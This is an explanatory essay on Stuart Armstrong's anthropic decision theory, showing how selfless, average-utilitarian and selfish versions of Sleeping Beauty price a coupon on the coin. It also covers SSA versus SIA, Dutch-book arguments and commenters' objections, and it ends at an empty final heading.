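# Selfish and average-utilitarian Sleeping Beauty in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

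## The Sleeping Beauty bet and Armstrong's way of solving it

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about what someone should believe when they do not know where or when they are. A fair coin toss determines whether a woman, Beauty, wakes once or twice. A drug erases her memory of each waking, and when she wakes she must judge the probability that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers answer 1/2 ("halfers") and others 1/3 ("thirders"). In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed setting aside the question of belief and asking what Beauty should pay for a bet on the coin. He found that her price depends on what she values.

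In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Armstrong argued that a Beauty who cares about average welfare would pay up to £0.50 for a ticket worth £1 on tails, just as a halfer would, and that a selfish Beauty would do the same. The result for average welfare follows from a short calculation, but the result for selfish agents needs an extra axiom. Armstrong later revised the selfish result, and by 2017 he held that one kind of selfish agent bets like a halfer and another like a thirder.

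Armstrong posted the original paper as a preprint in October 2011 and went through its arguments in six posts on the forum LessWrong from 1 to 6 November. He revised the paper in 2017, and the Future of Humanity Institute published it that September as a report, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*.

### The experiment and two sets of probabilities

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If the coin fell heads, that is her only waking. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. They never tell her what day it is when they wake her. She knows all of this in advance.

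Halfers argue that Beauty learns nothing by waking. On Sunday she gave heads a probability of 1/2 and already knew that she would wake, so she should still give it 1/2 when she does. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which brought the problem into the journals. Suppose Beauty wakes and learns that the coin fell tails. Monday and Tuesday feel exactly alike to her, so she should think them equally likely. Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday either way, so they could just as well toss the coin that night, and she should give a fair coin that hasn't been tossed an even chance of heads. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday, which is as likely as tails-and-Tuesday, and each gets 1/3.

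Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011) also describes a variant of this setup by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine, the "incubator", creates one person if the coin falls heads and two if it falls tails, in identical rooms. Unlike the standard setup, this variant has no Beauty on Sunday who could make a plan on behalf of all the others.

Bostrom also named the two assumptions that lead to the rival answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty keeps the coin's original probabilities for the two worlds and then treats herself as a random observer within whichever world is real. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were a random member of all the observers who might have existed, which favours worlds with more people in them. The full numbers are these, with rooms standing in for days in the incubator variant:

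| Beauty's situation | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday (Room 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday (Room 1) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday (Room 2) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, whatever the day | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, whatever the coin | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Both columns have problems. If Beauty is told that it is Monday, her SSA probability for heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. The SSA column also assumes that only Beauties count as observers. If a trillion bystanders are counted too, SSA also gives heads a probability of about 1/3. SIA avoids both problems, but anyone who accepts it must be nearly certain, before making any astronomical observations, that the universe contains a great many observers.

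### Why a probability does not settle the price

To turn the puzzle into a decision, Armstrong has someone offer Beauty a coupon every time she wakes. It costs £x and pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Her break-even price is the x at which she doesn't mind whether she buys. He assumes that her utility is linear in money, so a second pound is worth as much to her as the first. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) needs a different analysis because its Beauty maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected payoff. Her strategy is the same before she goes to sleep and after she wakes.

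Beauty's probability for tails doesn't by itself determine how much she should pay for a coupon. From that probability alone, one would expect a halfer to pay up to £1/2 and a thirder up to £2/3. But on tails she is offered the coupon twice, and how she should treat the other purchase depends on whether her choice now settles what her copy (or her other self on the other day) chooses, and whether she cares how that copy fares. If both are true, she should count two coupons on tails; otherwise she should count one.

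| Probability of tails | Coupons she counts on tails | Expected gain | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | one | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| 1/2 | two | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| 2/3 | one | 2/3 − x | £2/3 |
| 2/3 | two | 4/3 − 5x/3 | £4/5 |

A Beauty who pays £0.65 could therefore be a thirder who considers only the coupon in her hand, or a halfer who considers both. Philosophers had already met this problem in Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that a person will accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) gives the amounts. On Sunday Beauty buys a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking she buys another that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer considers each bet fair, but she loses 5 in total whether the coin lands heads or tails.

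The Dutch book works only if she evaluates each waking bet separately. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence of what she does on the other day. She therefore expects accepting to lose her 20 on tails and win her 10 on heads, so she refuses. A follower of causal decision theory counts only the effects of her present choice, so she leaves the other day's bet out of her calculation. Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books, as long as Beauty has the same information at every waking.

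Armstrong thinks that if a halfer and a thirder agree on every purchase they could face, "one half" and "one third" are little more than slogans. In *Anthropics* (2016), he complains that the literature has focused on these probabilities and neglected whether the copies see their actions as linked. The table supports the complaint better than it supports the conclusion. It shows that nobody can infer Beauty's credence from her bets alone. Elga asked what she should believe, and a person can think that question has an answer without thinking that betting will reveal it. But we don't need to settle the dispute about belief to work out what Beauty should pay for a coupon.

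### Linked decisions and the rule

Anthropic decision theory (ADT), Armstrong's replacement, starts from the fact that identical people in identical situations make the same choice. Armstrong calls two agents' decisions linked if both can prove that they will decide the same way, and if the proof still holds once they take into account that they know about the link. Beauty's decision is linked to her copy's but not to a stranger's. Beauty and the stranger would both pick up a twenty-pound note in the street, but if Beauty for some reason left it there, the stranger would still take it, while her copy would leave it too. To avoid old disputes about causation, Armstrong pictures the agents as computer programs. Two runs of one deterministic program on the same input must give the same output, and a program that knows its own code can rely on this.

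The condition about knowing matters when the agents are not quite identical. Suppose that on tails there are two people devoted to the same cause, but one of them dislikes trading and loses the equivalent of £0.05 if she buys. On heads there is one person, equally likely to be of either type. At a price of £0.60, if both assume their decisions are linked, buying has an expected value of £0.10 for the first and £0.05 for the second. Both buy, so the assumption was correct. At £0.66 the expected values are £0.01 and −£0.04, so the first would buy and the second would not, which makes the assumption wrong. Above £2/3 both refuse, so their decisions are linked again.

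Under ADT, an agent first finds all the decisions linked with her own, then maximises expected utility as if she controlled all of them. She weights the possible worlds by their non-anthropic probabilities, which are those of an outsider who draws no conclusion from existing or being awake. For Beauty, these are always 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Under SSA she would have to decide which observers count as "like her" before she could calculate, but under ADT the linked decisions determine the group. In *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”* Armstrong describes ADT as basically a piece of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before any evidence came in. He thinks his version needs fewer and more natural assumptions.

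### The selfless Beauty and the £2/3 benchmark

The rule's recommendation depends on Beauty's utility function, and in 2011 Armstrong distinguished four kinds of agent. A selfish agent cares only about her own welfare ("Give me that chocolate bar"). A selfless agent cares about some state of the world and not about anyone's welfare, including her own ("Save the rainforests"). Armstrong notes that selfless agents need not be nice, and that patriots arguably qualify. The other two kinds are altruists, who care about everybody. A total utilitarian adds up all the welfare in the world, while an average utilitarian divides that sum by the number of people. By 2017 Armstrong was calling the selfless agent "non-indexical", because one can state her goals without the word "I".

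The selfless agent is the easiest to price. In *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011) Armstrong has her think the matter through on Sunday. Money is only a means to her cause, and it doesn't matter which of her later selves earns it. If they buy at £x, the cause loses x on heads and gains 1 − x twice over on tails. The expected gain is

1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive whenever x is below 2/3. On Sunday, then, she wants her later selves to buy at any price under £2/3.

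To show that the woken Beauty will buy, Armstrong relies on a principle of consistency: if an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two times, the earlier self will never give up anything of value to change what the later self decides. Without this consistency an agent can be exploited, because someone whose preferences shift predictably will sell a thing today and buy it back for more tomorrow. At a price of £0.60, buying is worth £0.10 to the cause, so if the woken Beauty were going to refuse, Sunday's Beauty would pay five pence to make her accept. But by this principle Sunday's Beauty never has a reason to pay, so the woken Beauty must already be willing to buy.

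A commenter on the post objected that the two do not have the same knowledge, since the woken Beauty has information that Sunday's Beauty lacked. This is a fair objection to the original wording. The paper avoids it by referring to conditional decisions, meaning what Beauty will do given each thing she might learn, which Sunday's Beauty can judge.

Another of Conitzer's cases shows the benefit of this. Beauty now wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. In every white or black room, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". Waking in a white room, Beauty gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. If she also assumes, as an evidential decision theorist would, that she accepts in the black room whenever she accepts in the white one, the bet seems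 to be worth 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = 4. But when she evaluates it on Sunday, a policy of always accepting is worth 1/2 · 18 − 1/2 · 24 = −3. Conitzer adds an earlier bet that costs 20 and pays 42 on grey, so that if she accepts every bet she loses 2 whatever happens. This is true whether she is a halfer or a thirder. If she instead follows her Sunday evaluation of the whole policy, she refuses the bet offered in the rooms. It seems that Beauty can safely take her copies' decisions into account only if she does not also change her probabilities on waking.

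The incubator variant has no Sunday, so the copies have no earlier self to be consistent with. Armstrong offers two substitutes, which he regards as equivalent. In the first, he imagines an outside agent, a further copy with the same information and preferences, who would never give up anything of value to change what the others decide. In the second, the copies decide as if they were a single "total agent" in control of all their linked decisions. He admits that some readers will find the first too strong, since it assumes that adding a copy to the world changes nothing. The second is easier to accept for people who reason identically and want exactly the same thing. Both lead to the same calculation Beauty made on Sunday, and the price is again £2/3.

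A total utilitarian pays the same price, because on tails two people each gain 1 − x and she adds their gains together. So does a Beauty who is only copy-altruistic, which means that she cares about her copies as much as herself but may be selfish towards everyone else. The number of other people in the world doesn't affect the price, because the coupon doesn't change their welfare, which adds the same amount to the total whether or not she buys it.

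## Why an average utilitarian pays up to one half

An average utilitarian does almost the same sum as the selfless agent, with one term changed. Armstrong works it out for the incubator variant, and he assumes that the universe contains nobody except the people the machine creates. On heads there is one person, and buying costs her £x. On tails there are two. Their decisions are linked, so both buy, and each comes out £(1 − x) ahead. Together they gain 2(1 − x), but an average utilitarian divides that by the two people in the world, which leaves 1 − x. The expected gain from buying is

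1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

so she buys at any price below £0.50.

The second winner does not change the average gain because she adds the same gain to the total and one more person to divide it by. At £0.60, where a total utilitarian expects to gain £0.10, an average utilitarian expects to lose £0.10. If tails produces n people, a total utilitarian breaks even at £n/(n + 1), so for a million people she would pay almost £1, while an average utilitarian would still pay only up to £0.50.

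### Averaging over one's own awakenings

This calculation fits the original experiment less well. Only one woman takes part, however the coin falls, so an average over people has the same divisor in both worlds. An average utilitarian would pay £2/3, just like a total utilitarian. Beauty would pay £0.50 only if she averaged over her awakenings, and it isn't obvious why anyone would treat her own life that way.

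Armstrong explains this with a story. Beauty takes her winnings and losses in chocolate, which she eats on the spot, and the researchers wake her for good a week after the experiment. She values the memory of pleasure. On tails she has eaten twice, but the drug has erased her memory of one occasion, so she remembers a single portion. When she plans on Sunday, she therefore counts −x on heads and 1 − x, once, on tails.

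This seems fine as a reason for paying £0.50, since a person can care about what she will remember. Caring about that even protects her from Hitchcock's Dutch book, the pair of bets that costs a halfer 5 whichever way the coin lands. If the bets are settled in chocolate, then on tails she remembers winning 15 on Sunday's bet and losing 10 on one waking bet. That is a remembered gain of 5, so she no longer faces a sure loss in what she cares about.

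The story is less convincing as an example of averaging, because Beauty remembers only Tuesday's chocolate, not the mean of the two days. If the researchers gave her four pieces on Monday and none on Tuesday, the average would be two and she would remember none. The two measures match here only because she makes the same choice about the same coupon on both days. The story also assumes that she doesn't care about the taste while she is eating. If she does, she gets pleasure twice under tails, and her price goes back up to £2/3.

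### Counting copies or counting experiments

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* points out that the same split appears in long-run frequencies. Suppose someone runs the incubator a million times and asks everyone it creates to guess the coin. About 500,000 runs land heads and create 500,000 people, while the other 500,000 land tails and create a million. If everyone guesses tails, a million of the 1.5 million people are right, which is 2/3. Copies in the same experiment guess alike, so we can also score each experiment once. Guessing tails is then right in half the experiments, as is guessing heads. The first count matches SIA's odds and the second matches SSA's, so frequencies can't settle the dispute unless we first choose whether to count people or experiments.

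Philosophers face the same choice when they measure the accuracy of a belief. Suppose Beauty's credence in heads is h, and her penalty at each awakening is the squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − h)² on heads and h² on tails. If we average the penalties over her awakenings, the expected penalty is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is smallest at h = 1/2. If we add the penalties instead, the tails penalty counts twice, and the expected total is ½(1 − h)² + h², which is smallest at h = 1/3. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton observed this in 2005 and thought both measures defensible.

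Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, argues for averaging rather than adding. He imagines Fred, whom a teleporter will recreate overnight on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two moons if it lands tails. If we add, Fred should wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Adding also implies that someone undecided about the version of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split should grow increasingly confident in it without any evidence. It can even imply that it is better, as far as knowledge goes, to split into many people with wildly inaccurate beliefs than to stay one person with accurate ones. Schwarz calls this a repugnant conclusion, after a well-known objection to total utilitarianism.

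These arguments are about what Beauty should believe, and they don't show that anyone should also average welfare. A person could score beliefs in Schwarz's way and still think that two people enjoying chocolate is twice as good as one.

### Who belongs in the average

The price of £0.50 relies on the assumption of an otherwise empty universe. Suppose there are also Ω outsiders, and Beauty cares about them too. One person's loss on heads now lowers the average by x/(1 + Ω), and two people's gains on tails raise it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω). She breaks even when these are equal, at

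x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

| Outsiders (Ω) | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.50 |
| 1 | £0.57 |
| 10 | £0.65 |
| Very many | £2/3 |

In a large population, one extra Beauty hardly changes the divisor in the average, so the two Beauties' gains add up. An average utilitarian who cared about everyone alive on Earth would have a maximum price within a billionth of a pound of £2/3, and her bets on this coin would be indistinguishable from a total utilitarian's. In a populated world, an average utilitarian still stops at £0.50 only if she is copy-altruistic, meaning that she leaves outsiders out of the average.

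Armstrong compares this with SSA's sensitivity to bystanders, who move its answers closer to SIA's if they belong to the reference class, the group of observers among whom one counts oneself. With one outsider, a Beauty is one of two observers on heads and two of three on tails. Under SSA, someone who learns that she is a Beauty gives tails a probability of (2/3)/(1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7, or about 0.57. This equals the average utilitarian's price in the table, and the two match for every other Ω as well. However, a believer in SSA has to justify one reference class as the correct one, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. An average utilitarian only has to say whom she cares about, and two people can answer differently without either being mistaken.

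The price also depends on how the possible people are divided among worlds. A commenter on Armstrong's post, Manfred, added a second coin toss. Heads-heads produces one person, heads-tails nobody, and tails-heads and tails-tails one person each. There is still one possible buyer under heads and two under tails, but the two now live in separate worlds. Each buyer is alone in her world, so her gain is that world's average. The expected gain is therefore ¼(−x) + ¼(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x), and the price rises to £2/3. Armstrong replied that if you average over the people in a world, who is in that world is very important. That's true, but it means an average utilitarian's price can change just because the same three possible purchases are spread over more worlds.

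Another commenter, Wei Dai, showed what can go wrong when the average covers too few people. An experimenter pulls 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Intuitively, she should be willing to pay anything below $0.99. An average utilitarian who counts all 100 people agrees, because if everyone who hears "heads" buys at price x, 99 people gain 1 − x if the coin landed heads, and one person loses x if it landed tails. If she averages only over the people who heard "heads", the average gain is 1 − x in the first case and the average loss is x in the second, so she stops at $0.50, just as she would with no announcement. Armstrong's first response was that she must also allow for being more likely to hear "heads" when the coin landed heads.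 This restores the $0.99, but only by putting back into the probabilities the evidence that the narrow average left out.

### The Doomsday coupons

Averaging also has an odd effect on bets about humanity's future. The Doomsday argument uses SSA to conclude that extinction is probably nearer than ordinary evidence suggests. If humanity survives very long, almost all humans live later than we do, and it would be surprising to find ourselves so early. In 2011 Armstrong saw no serious version of this argument in ADT, partly because average utilitarians have no direct stake in whether the species dies out. The revised *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* uses two coupons to construct a version for average utilitarians.

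Let Ω now stand for the number of humans if the species survives, ω for the smaller number if it doesn't, and p for the probability of survival. The first coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and the second pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability happens. To an average utilitarian, the first is worth p/Ω and the second is worth p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]. The second is worth more because it can pay out in the less populous world, where giving one person a pound raises the average more.

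Suppose p is 1/2 and survival means ten times as many humans. To an average utilitarian, the unrelated coupon is worth 5.5 times as much as the survival coupon. Someone who accepted the Doomsday argument would give survival a probability of 1/11 and the unrelated event 1/2. If she cared only about collecting the pound, she would value the coupons in the same ratio.

Armstrong nevertheless calls the preference a quirk of average utilitarianism, not a prediction of extinction, because the average utilitarian gives both events the same probability. If each coupon paid £1 to every human instead of to one, either payout would raise the average by £1, and she would value both coupons at p. The believer in Doomsday would still prefer the coupon on the unrelated event.

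### Does a price of one half show a belief of one half?

If two people can agree on the relative price of those coupons and disagree about extinction, Beauty's £0.50 may not show that she gives tails a probability of 1/2. Armstrong's general explanation has to do with responsibility. He imagines that all the copies must vote unanimously on a policy. Being identical, they vote alike. With two copies, each could take responsibility for half the outcome, or for all of it, since the policy would fail without her vote. He associates divided responsibility with causal decision theory and total responsibility with evidential decision theory. For an average utilitarian buying the coupon in an empty universe, the combinations come out like this:

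| Probabilities | Responsibility on tails | Expected gain | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | total | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| SIA | divided | 1/3 − 2x/3 | £1/2 |
| SIA | total | 2/3 − x | £2/3 |
| SSA | divided | 1/4 − 3x/4 | £1/3 |

So an average utilitarian who thinks tails twice as likely as heads may still refuse to pay more than £0.50. SIA doubles the odds of tails, but divided responsibility halves the weight she gives to her gain or loss on tails, so the two effects cancel. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong goes further and says that the first two kinds of agent will agree on every decision, which is why he calls their probabilities slogans.

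But the two kinds of agent sometimes decide differently, as in a game with a three-sided coin that Conitzer (2015) describes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* Beauty wakes twice: in a red room and a grey room on heads, in a blue room and a grey room on tails, and in a red room and a blue room if the coin lands on its edge. She has nothing to decide in the grey room. In the red and blue rooms she can choose Left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads or tails, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed on its edge. She wants the largest total payout.

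Suppose she wakes in the red room. Every outcome involves two awakenings, so SSA and SIA agree that heads and edge are equally likely. Left is worth 1.5. Right is worth 1 if she counts only her own share, and 2 if she also counts the blue room, where she will surely make the same choice. So a believer in SIA with divided responsibility chooses Left, and a believer in SSA with total responsibility chooses Right. In the coupon case, SIA raises the odds of tails by a factor that happens to equal the number of linked decisions. In this game SIA doesn't change the odds, but edge still involves two linked decisions.

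A change in credences can also make up for a change in decision theory in problems quite unlike Sleeping Beauty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a further thousand dollars untouched. A causal decision theorist normally takes both the box and the thousand. But if she thinks there is an even chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running, leaving the thousand is worth $499,500 more to her than taking it. They show that suitable beliefs about where the agent is can support the policy that looked best in advance whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. When the predictor's behaviour can change abruptly, there are cases in which no reasonable set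 of such beliefs will always support that policy.

Beauty's credence would still have meaning even if the equivalence were perfect, because it is her judgment of what her information supports, whether or not she ever bets. Any choice depends on probabilities, values and a view of what the choice affects. We don't consider an ordinary gambler's beliefs meaningless just because a different combination of these would have led to the same bet. We can ask Beauty what she thinks and examine her reasons.

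Philosophers do examine such reasons without mentioning money. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) has Beauty wake on both Monday and Tuesday. She sees the result of one fair coin toss on Monday and of another on Tuesday, without knowing which day it is. If she sees heads, the probability that the two coins match should surely still be 1/2. But one popular version of halfing eliminates the worlds her evidence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. That leaves heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, so the probability of a match falls to 1/3. It would also fall to 1/3 if she saw tails, so she could have predicted the change on Sunday. SSA gives 1/2 because it treats her present awakening as randomly selected from the two. The example therefore rules out the first version of halfing but not the one based on SSA.

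### What bets can show about belief

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, accepts that Beauty's credences need not match her betting odds but, unlike Armstrong, concludes that one's decision theory helps determine what one should believe. Hitchcock's bets already count against halfers who use causal decision theory, and Briggs adds a Dutch book against thirders who use evidential decision theory. In Briggs's Dutch book, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, then at each waking accepts a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, so she loses 5 overall either way. Together, these arguments leave causal decision theorists with a credence of 1/3 in heads and evidential ones with 1/2.

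Schwarz doubts that causal thirders are as safe as this suggests. In his example, Beauty accepts a deal on Sunday that wins 8 on heads and loses 7 on tails. Each time she wakes, she may say "deal". On heads, she loses 9 if she says it. On tails, she wins a total of 6 if she says it on both days, and nothing otherwise. A thirder who is confident that she says it on the other day will say it now, and she loses 1 overall however the coin falls. In this game, the value of saying "deal" on one day depends on whether she says it on the other. Conitzer proves that a causal thirder always maximises her expected total payout in "additive" games, where there is no such dependence, and that a causal halfer sometimes fails to.

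In his example of the failure, at each waking Left pays 3 if the coin fell heads and Right pays 2 if it fell tails. The halfer chooses Left because she expects 1.5 from it and 1 from Right, even though always choosing Right has a higher expected total, 2 rather than 1.5. This is a mistake only if we add the two tails payouts. If we average them, Left is worth 1.5 and Right is worth 1, so the halfer chooses what an average utilitarian would want. We therefore can't tell from total payouts whether someone has a bad credence or different values.

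Conitzer warns against inferring credences from winnings, and his first example doesn't involve a coin. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. A causal decision theorist who assumes that she does the same thing on the other two days, whatever it is, calculates that pressing Right now will earn her an extra $100. She therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have earned her $200. Conitzer then adds a coin that leads to this game 99% of the time and otherwise to one that pays $100 for each Left. A Beauty who reverses these probabilities will press Left and earn more on average than one who has them right.

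Conitzer suggests a cleaner test, also involving chocolate, in which a short-sighted Beauty gets her reward immediately and doesn't care what she eats on any other day. In an additive game she has no reason to think about her other choices, so her price should match her credence, at £1/2 if she is a halfer and £2/3 if she is a thirder. Armstrong's Beauty instead values the memory of the chocolate, and her price of £0.50 comes from a plan she made on Sunday, when halfers and thirders agree about the coin. Conitzer suspects that a case as restricted as his own may teach us little that we couldn't learn by asking Beauty what she believes.

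## The selfish Beauty: the argument from equivalence and the problem of precommitment

Unlike the Beauties considered so far, selfish Beauties disagree with their copies about which outcomes are good. Each one thinks "everything to me", but "me" refers to a different person in each room, so one wants the chocolate delivered to Room 1 and the other wants it delivered to Room 2. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

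This kind of selfishness is easy to imagine in the incubator variant, where the two people have no history together. In the original experiment, Beauty would have to place no value on days she won't remember. Her Monday self might then refuse to give up one chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three.

The consistency principle can't be used to set a price for selfish agents, because it relies on the Sunday self and the woken self wanting the same thing, as the selfless Beauty's did. Its two substitutes in the incubator variant fail for the same reason, since no single "total agent" could want what both copies want.

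The coin's fairness alone doesn't settle how much buying is worth to a selfish Beauty. She loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, so buying is worth 1/2 − x if she considers them equally likely. But a thirder would say that a woken Beauty should think tails twice as likely as heads, which makes buying worth 2/3 − x. Armstrong avoided this dispute for the selfless Beauty by calculating the expected value on Sunday, when everyone agrees that heads and tails are equally likely. He needs some other reason to use even odds for the selfish Beauty.

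### The argument from equivalence

Armstrong's reason comes from comparing the selfish Beauty with an average utilitarian in the same incubator experiment, with nobody else in the universe. Both face the same setup, by which he means the possible worlds, their probabilities, the number of agents in each and the decisions those agents face. Their decisions are also linked in the same way, because identical copies either all buy or all refuse. Their payoffs match too. Refusing is worth nothing to either of them, and buying costs either of them x on heads. On tails, the selfish Beauty gains 1 − x from her own coupon and ignores the other one, while the average utilitarian averages the gains from both coupons, which also gives 1 − x.

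Armstrong then adds an axiom he calls "isomorphic decisions". Agents should decide alike in any two situations that have the same setup, the same links between decisions, and the same value of each linked choice to the people making it, provided that everyone involved knows the situations match. The average utilitarian pays at most £0.50, so the selfish Beauty should do the same. The axiom doesn't require her to decide like the total utilitarian, who gains 2(1 − x) on tails.

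*Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, the last of Armstrong's 2011 posts, derives the same figures differently. He imagines a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two copies on tails each count the other's gain as a loss. Their gains cancel on tails, so she won't pay anything for the coupon. A selfish Beauty, he says, is a 50-50 mixture of a selfless Beauty and an Anti-Beauty. On heads both lose x. On tails the selfless Beauty gains 2(1 − x) and the Anti-Beauty gains nothing, which averages to 1 − x. This confirms the selfish Beauty's payoffs, but it doesn't show that she should weight the two worlds equally.

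The same post applies the result to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells them not to bother, and offers odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe. Under ADT, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he doesn't care that vast numbers of his counterparts would win the same bet. A total utilitarian accepts the long odds because he counts their winnings too. This seems much less absurd than the original, and is probably the most appealing consequence of the selfish result.

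### A deal among selfish people

A causal decision theorist could object that the axiom tacitly relies on evidential reasoning, because it rules out outcomes in which the copies choose differently, although no copy causes another's choice. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* answers that even causal decision theorists would want other people, including their own future copies, to follow the axiom. Only selfish Beauties need it, so Armstrong suggests thinking of it as a deal they would all like everyone to adopt.

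It's hard to see what anyone would gain from this deal in the coupon case. When one selfish Beauty buys a coupon, the other is no better or worse off, so neither has anything to offer. A selfish thirder would even think she was losing by the deal, because at £0.60 she expects to make nearly seven pence on a coupon and the deal requires her to refuse it. The idea makes more sense when people don't yet know which copy they are and the terms of a bet depend on which one they are.

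### Manfred's two tests

Manfred, the commenter who added the second coin toss, tested the axiom twice. One test was a game with ten people and no copying. If a coin lands heads, the organiser picks one of the ten at random as a "decider", and on tails he picks nine. Each decider says "yea" or "nay". Nay pays her $700 either way, while yea pays $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. Before she knows whether the organiser will pick her, a selfish person values a policy of saying yea at

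1/2 · 1/10 · 100 + 1/2 · 9/10 · 1000 = 455,

and a policy of saying nay at 350.

Manfred thought an altruist would disagree, because he calculated that yea was worth 550 and nay 700. Armstrong replied that those figures apply to a selfless agent, who counts one overall result for each coin toss. An average utilitarian adds up the deciders' payments and divides by ten. This gives 1/2 · (100 + 9 · 1000)/10 = 455 for yea and 350 for nay, the same values as for the selfish person.

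The axiom holds here, but this is an easy test. If the same ten people exist whatever happens, and each is equally likely to be picked, then one person's expected payment is the group's average payment. The thirder's objection is about cases where the coin determines how many people exist.

The second toss was a harder test. It puts the two tails people in separate worlds, which raises the average utilitarian's price from £0.50 to £2/3. Armstrong's original wording of the axiom did not count this as a relevant change, since there were still three possible buyers with the same personal payoffs. He therefore added the requirement that the setup be the same, including the same worlds with the same numbers of people.

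The new wording removes the contradiction, but it requires the selfish Beauty to pay £0.50 when the two tails people share a world and £2/3 when they don't. The difference makes sense for an average utilitarian, who divides the two people's gains by two only if they share a world. It is odd for a selfish person who ignores everyone else, because she has no such reason to care whether they do. She must still pay different prices because the axiom requires her to match the average utilitarian in each setup separately.

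Manfred had a further objection. Suppose two people both assign −x to the heads world and 1 − x to the tails world. One weights the worlds equally, gets (1 − 2x)/2, and will pay up to £0.50. The other gives the tails world double weight because it has two deciders in it, gets (2 − 3x)/2, and will pay up to £2/3. They agree on the decisions, the probabilities and the utilities, and differ only in how they combine them. Armstrong did not reply in that exchange. The objection seems right that the axiom assumes a selfish Beauty should weight the worlds as an average utilitarian does, which a thirder has no reason to grant.

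### The ticket in Room 1

Wei Dai asked what happens when a selfish Beauty finds out where she is. Suppose in the incubator variant that she learns she is in Room 1, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 on heads.

Armstrong first has her consider the offer before she hears the news. If she commits to buying at £x should she turn out to be in Room 1, then on heads she gains 1 − x. On tails there is a 50% chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so the commitment costs her x/2. Its expected value is

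1/2 · (1 − x) + 1/2 · (−x/2) = 1/2 · (1 − 3x/2),

and she would commit to any price below £2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, her loss on tails is the full x. Buying is now worth

1/2 · (1 − x) + 1/2 · (−x) = 1/2 − x,

and she won't go above £0.50.

According to Armstrong, the news changed the selfish Beauty's utility as well as her information. Her utility on tails used to be the average of the welfare in the two rooms, and now it is the welfare in Room 1 alone. An average utilitarian still averages over both rooms when she knows which one she is in, so she still pays up to £2/3. The axiom still holds, because the two women's payoffs no longer match, but it makes the women equivalent only while they don't know their rooms.

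In ADT, the selfish Beauty's utility function changes when she learns which room she is in, which is a strange way to describe someone who cared only about herself all along. Normally we would say that her values stayed the same and she found out which person she was. That is hard to say in ADT, because ADT works with the probabilities of whole worlds, and "I am in Room 1" is not a fact about a whole world. Armstrong instead puts her uncertainty about her room into her utility function, as an average over the rooms, so the function has to change when she learns where she is.

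There is an argument for each price. The machine could create the woman in Room 1 first and toss the coin afterwards. She would then be betting on a future toss of a fair coin, and £0.65 looks like a bad price for an even chance of £1. But committing to pay £0.65 was a good policy before she knew her room, since on tails she might have been the one who didn't have to pay.

### A loss in every room

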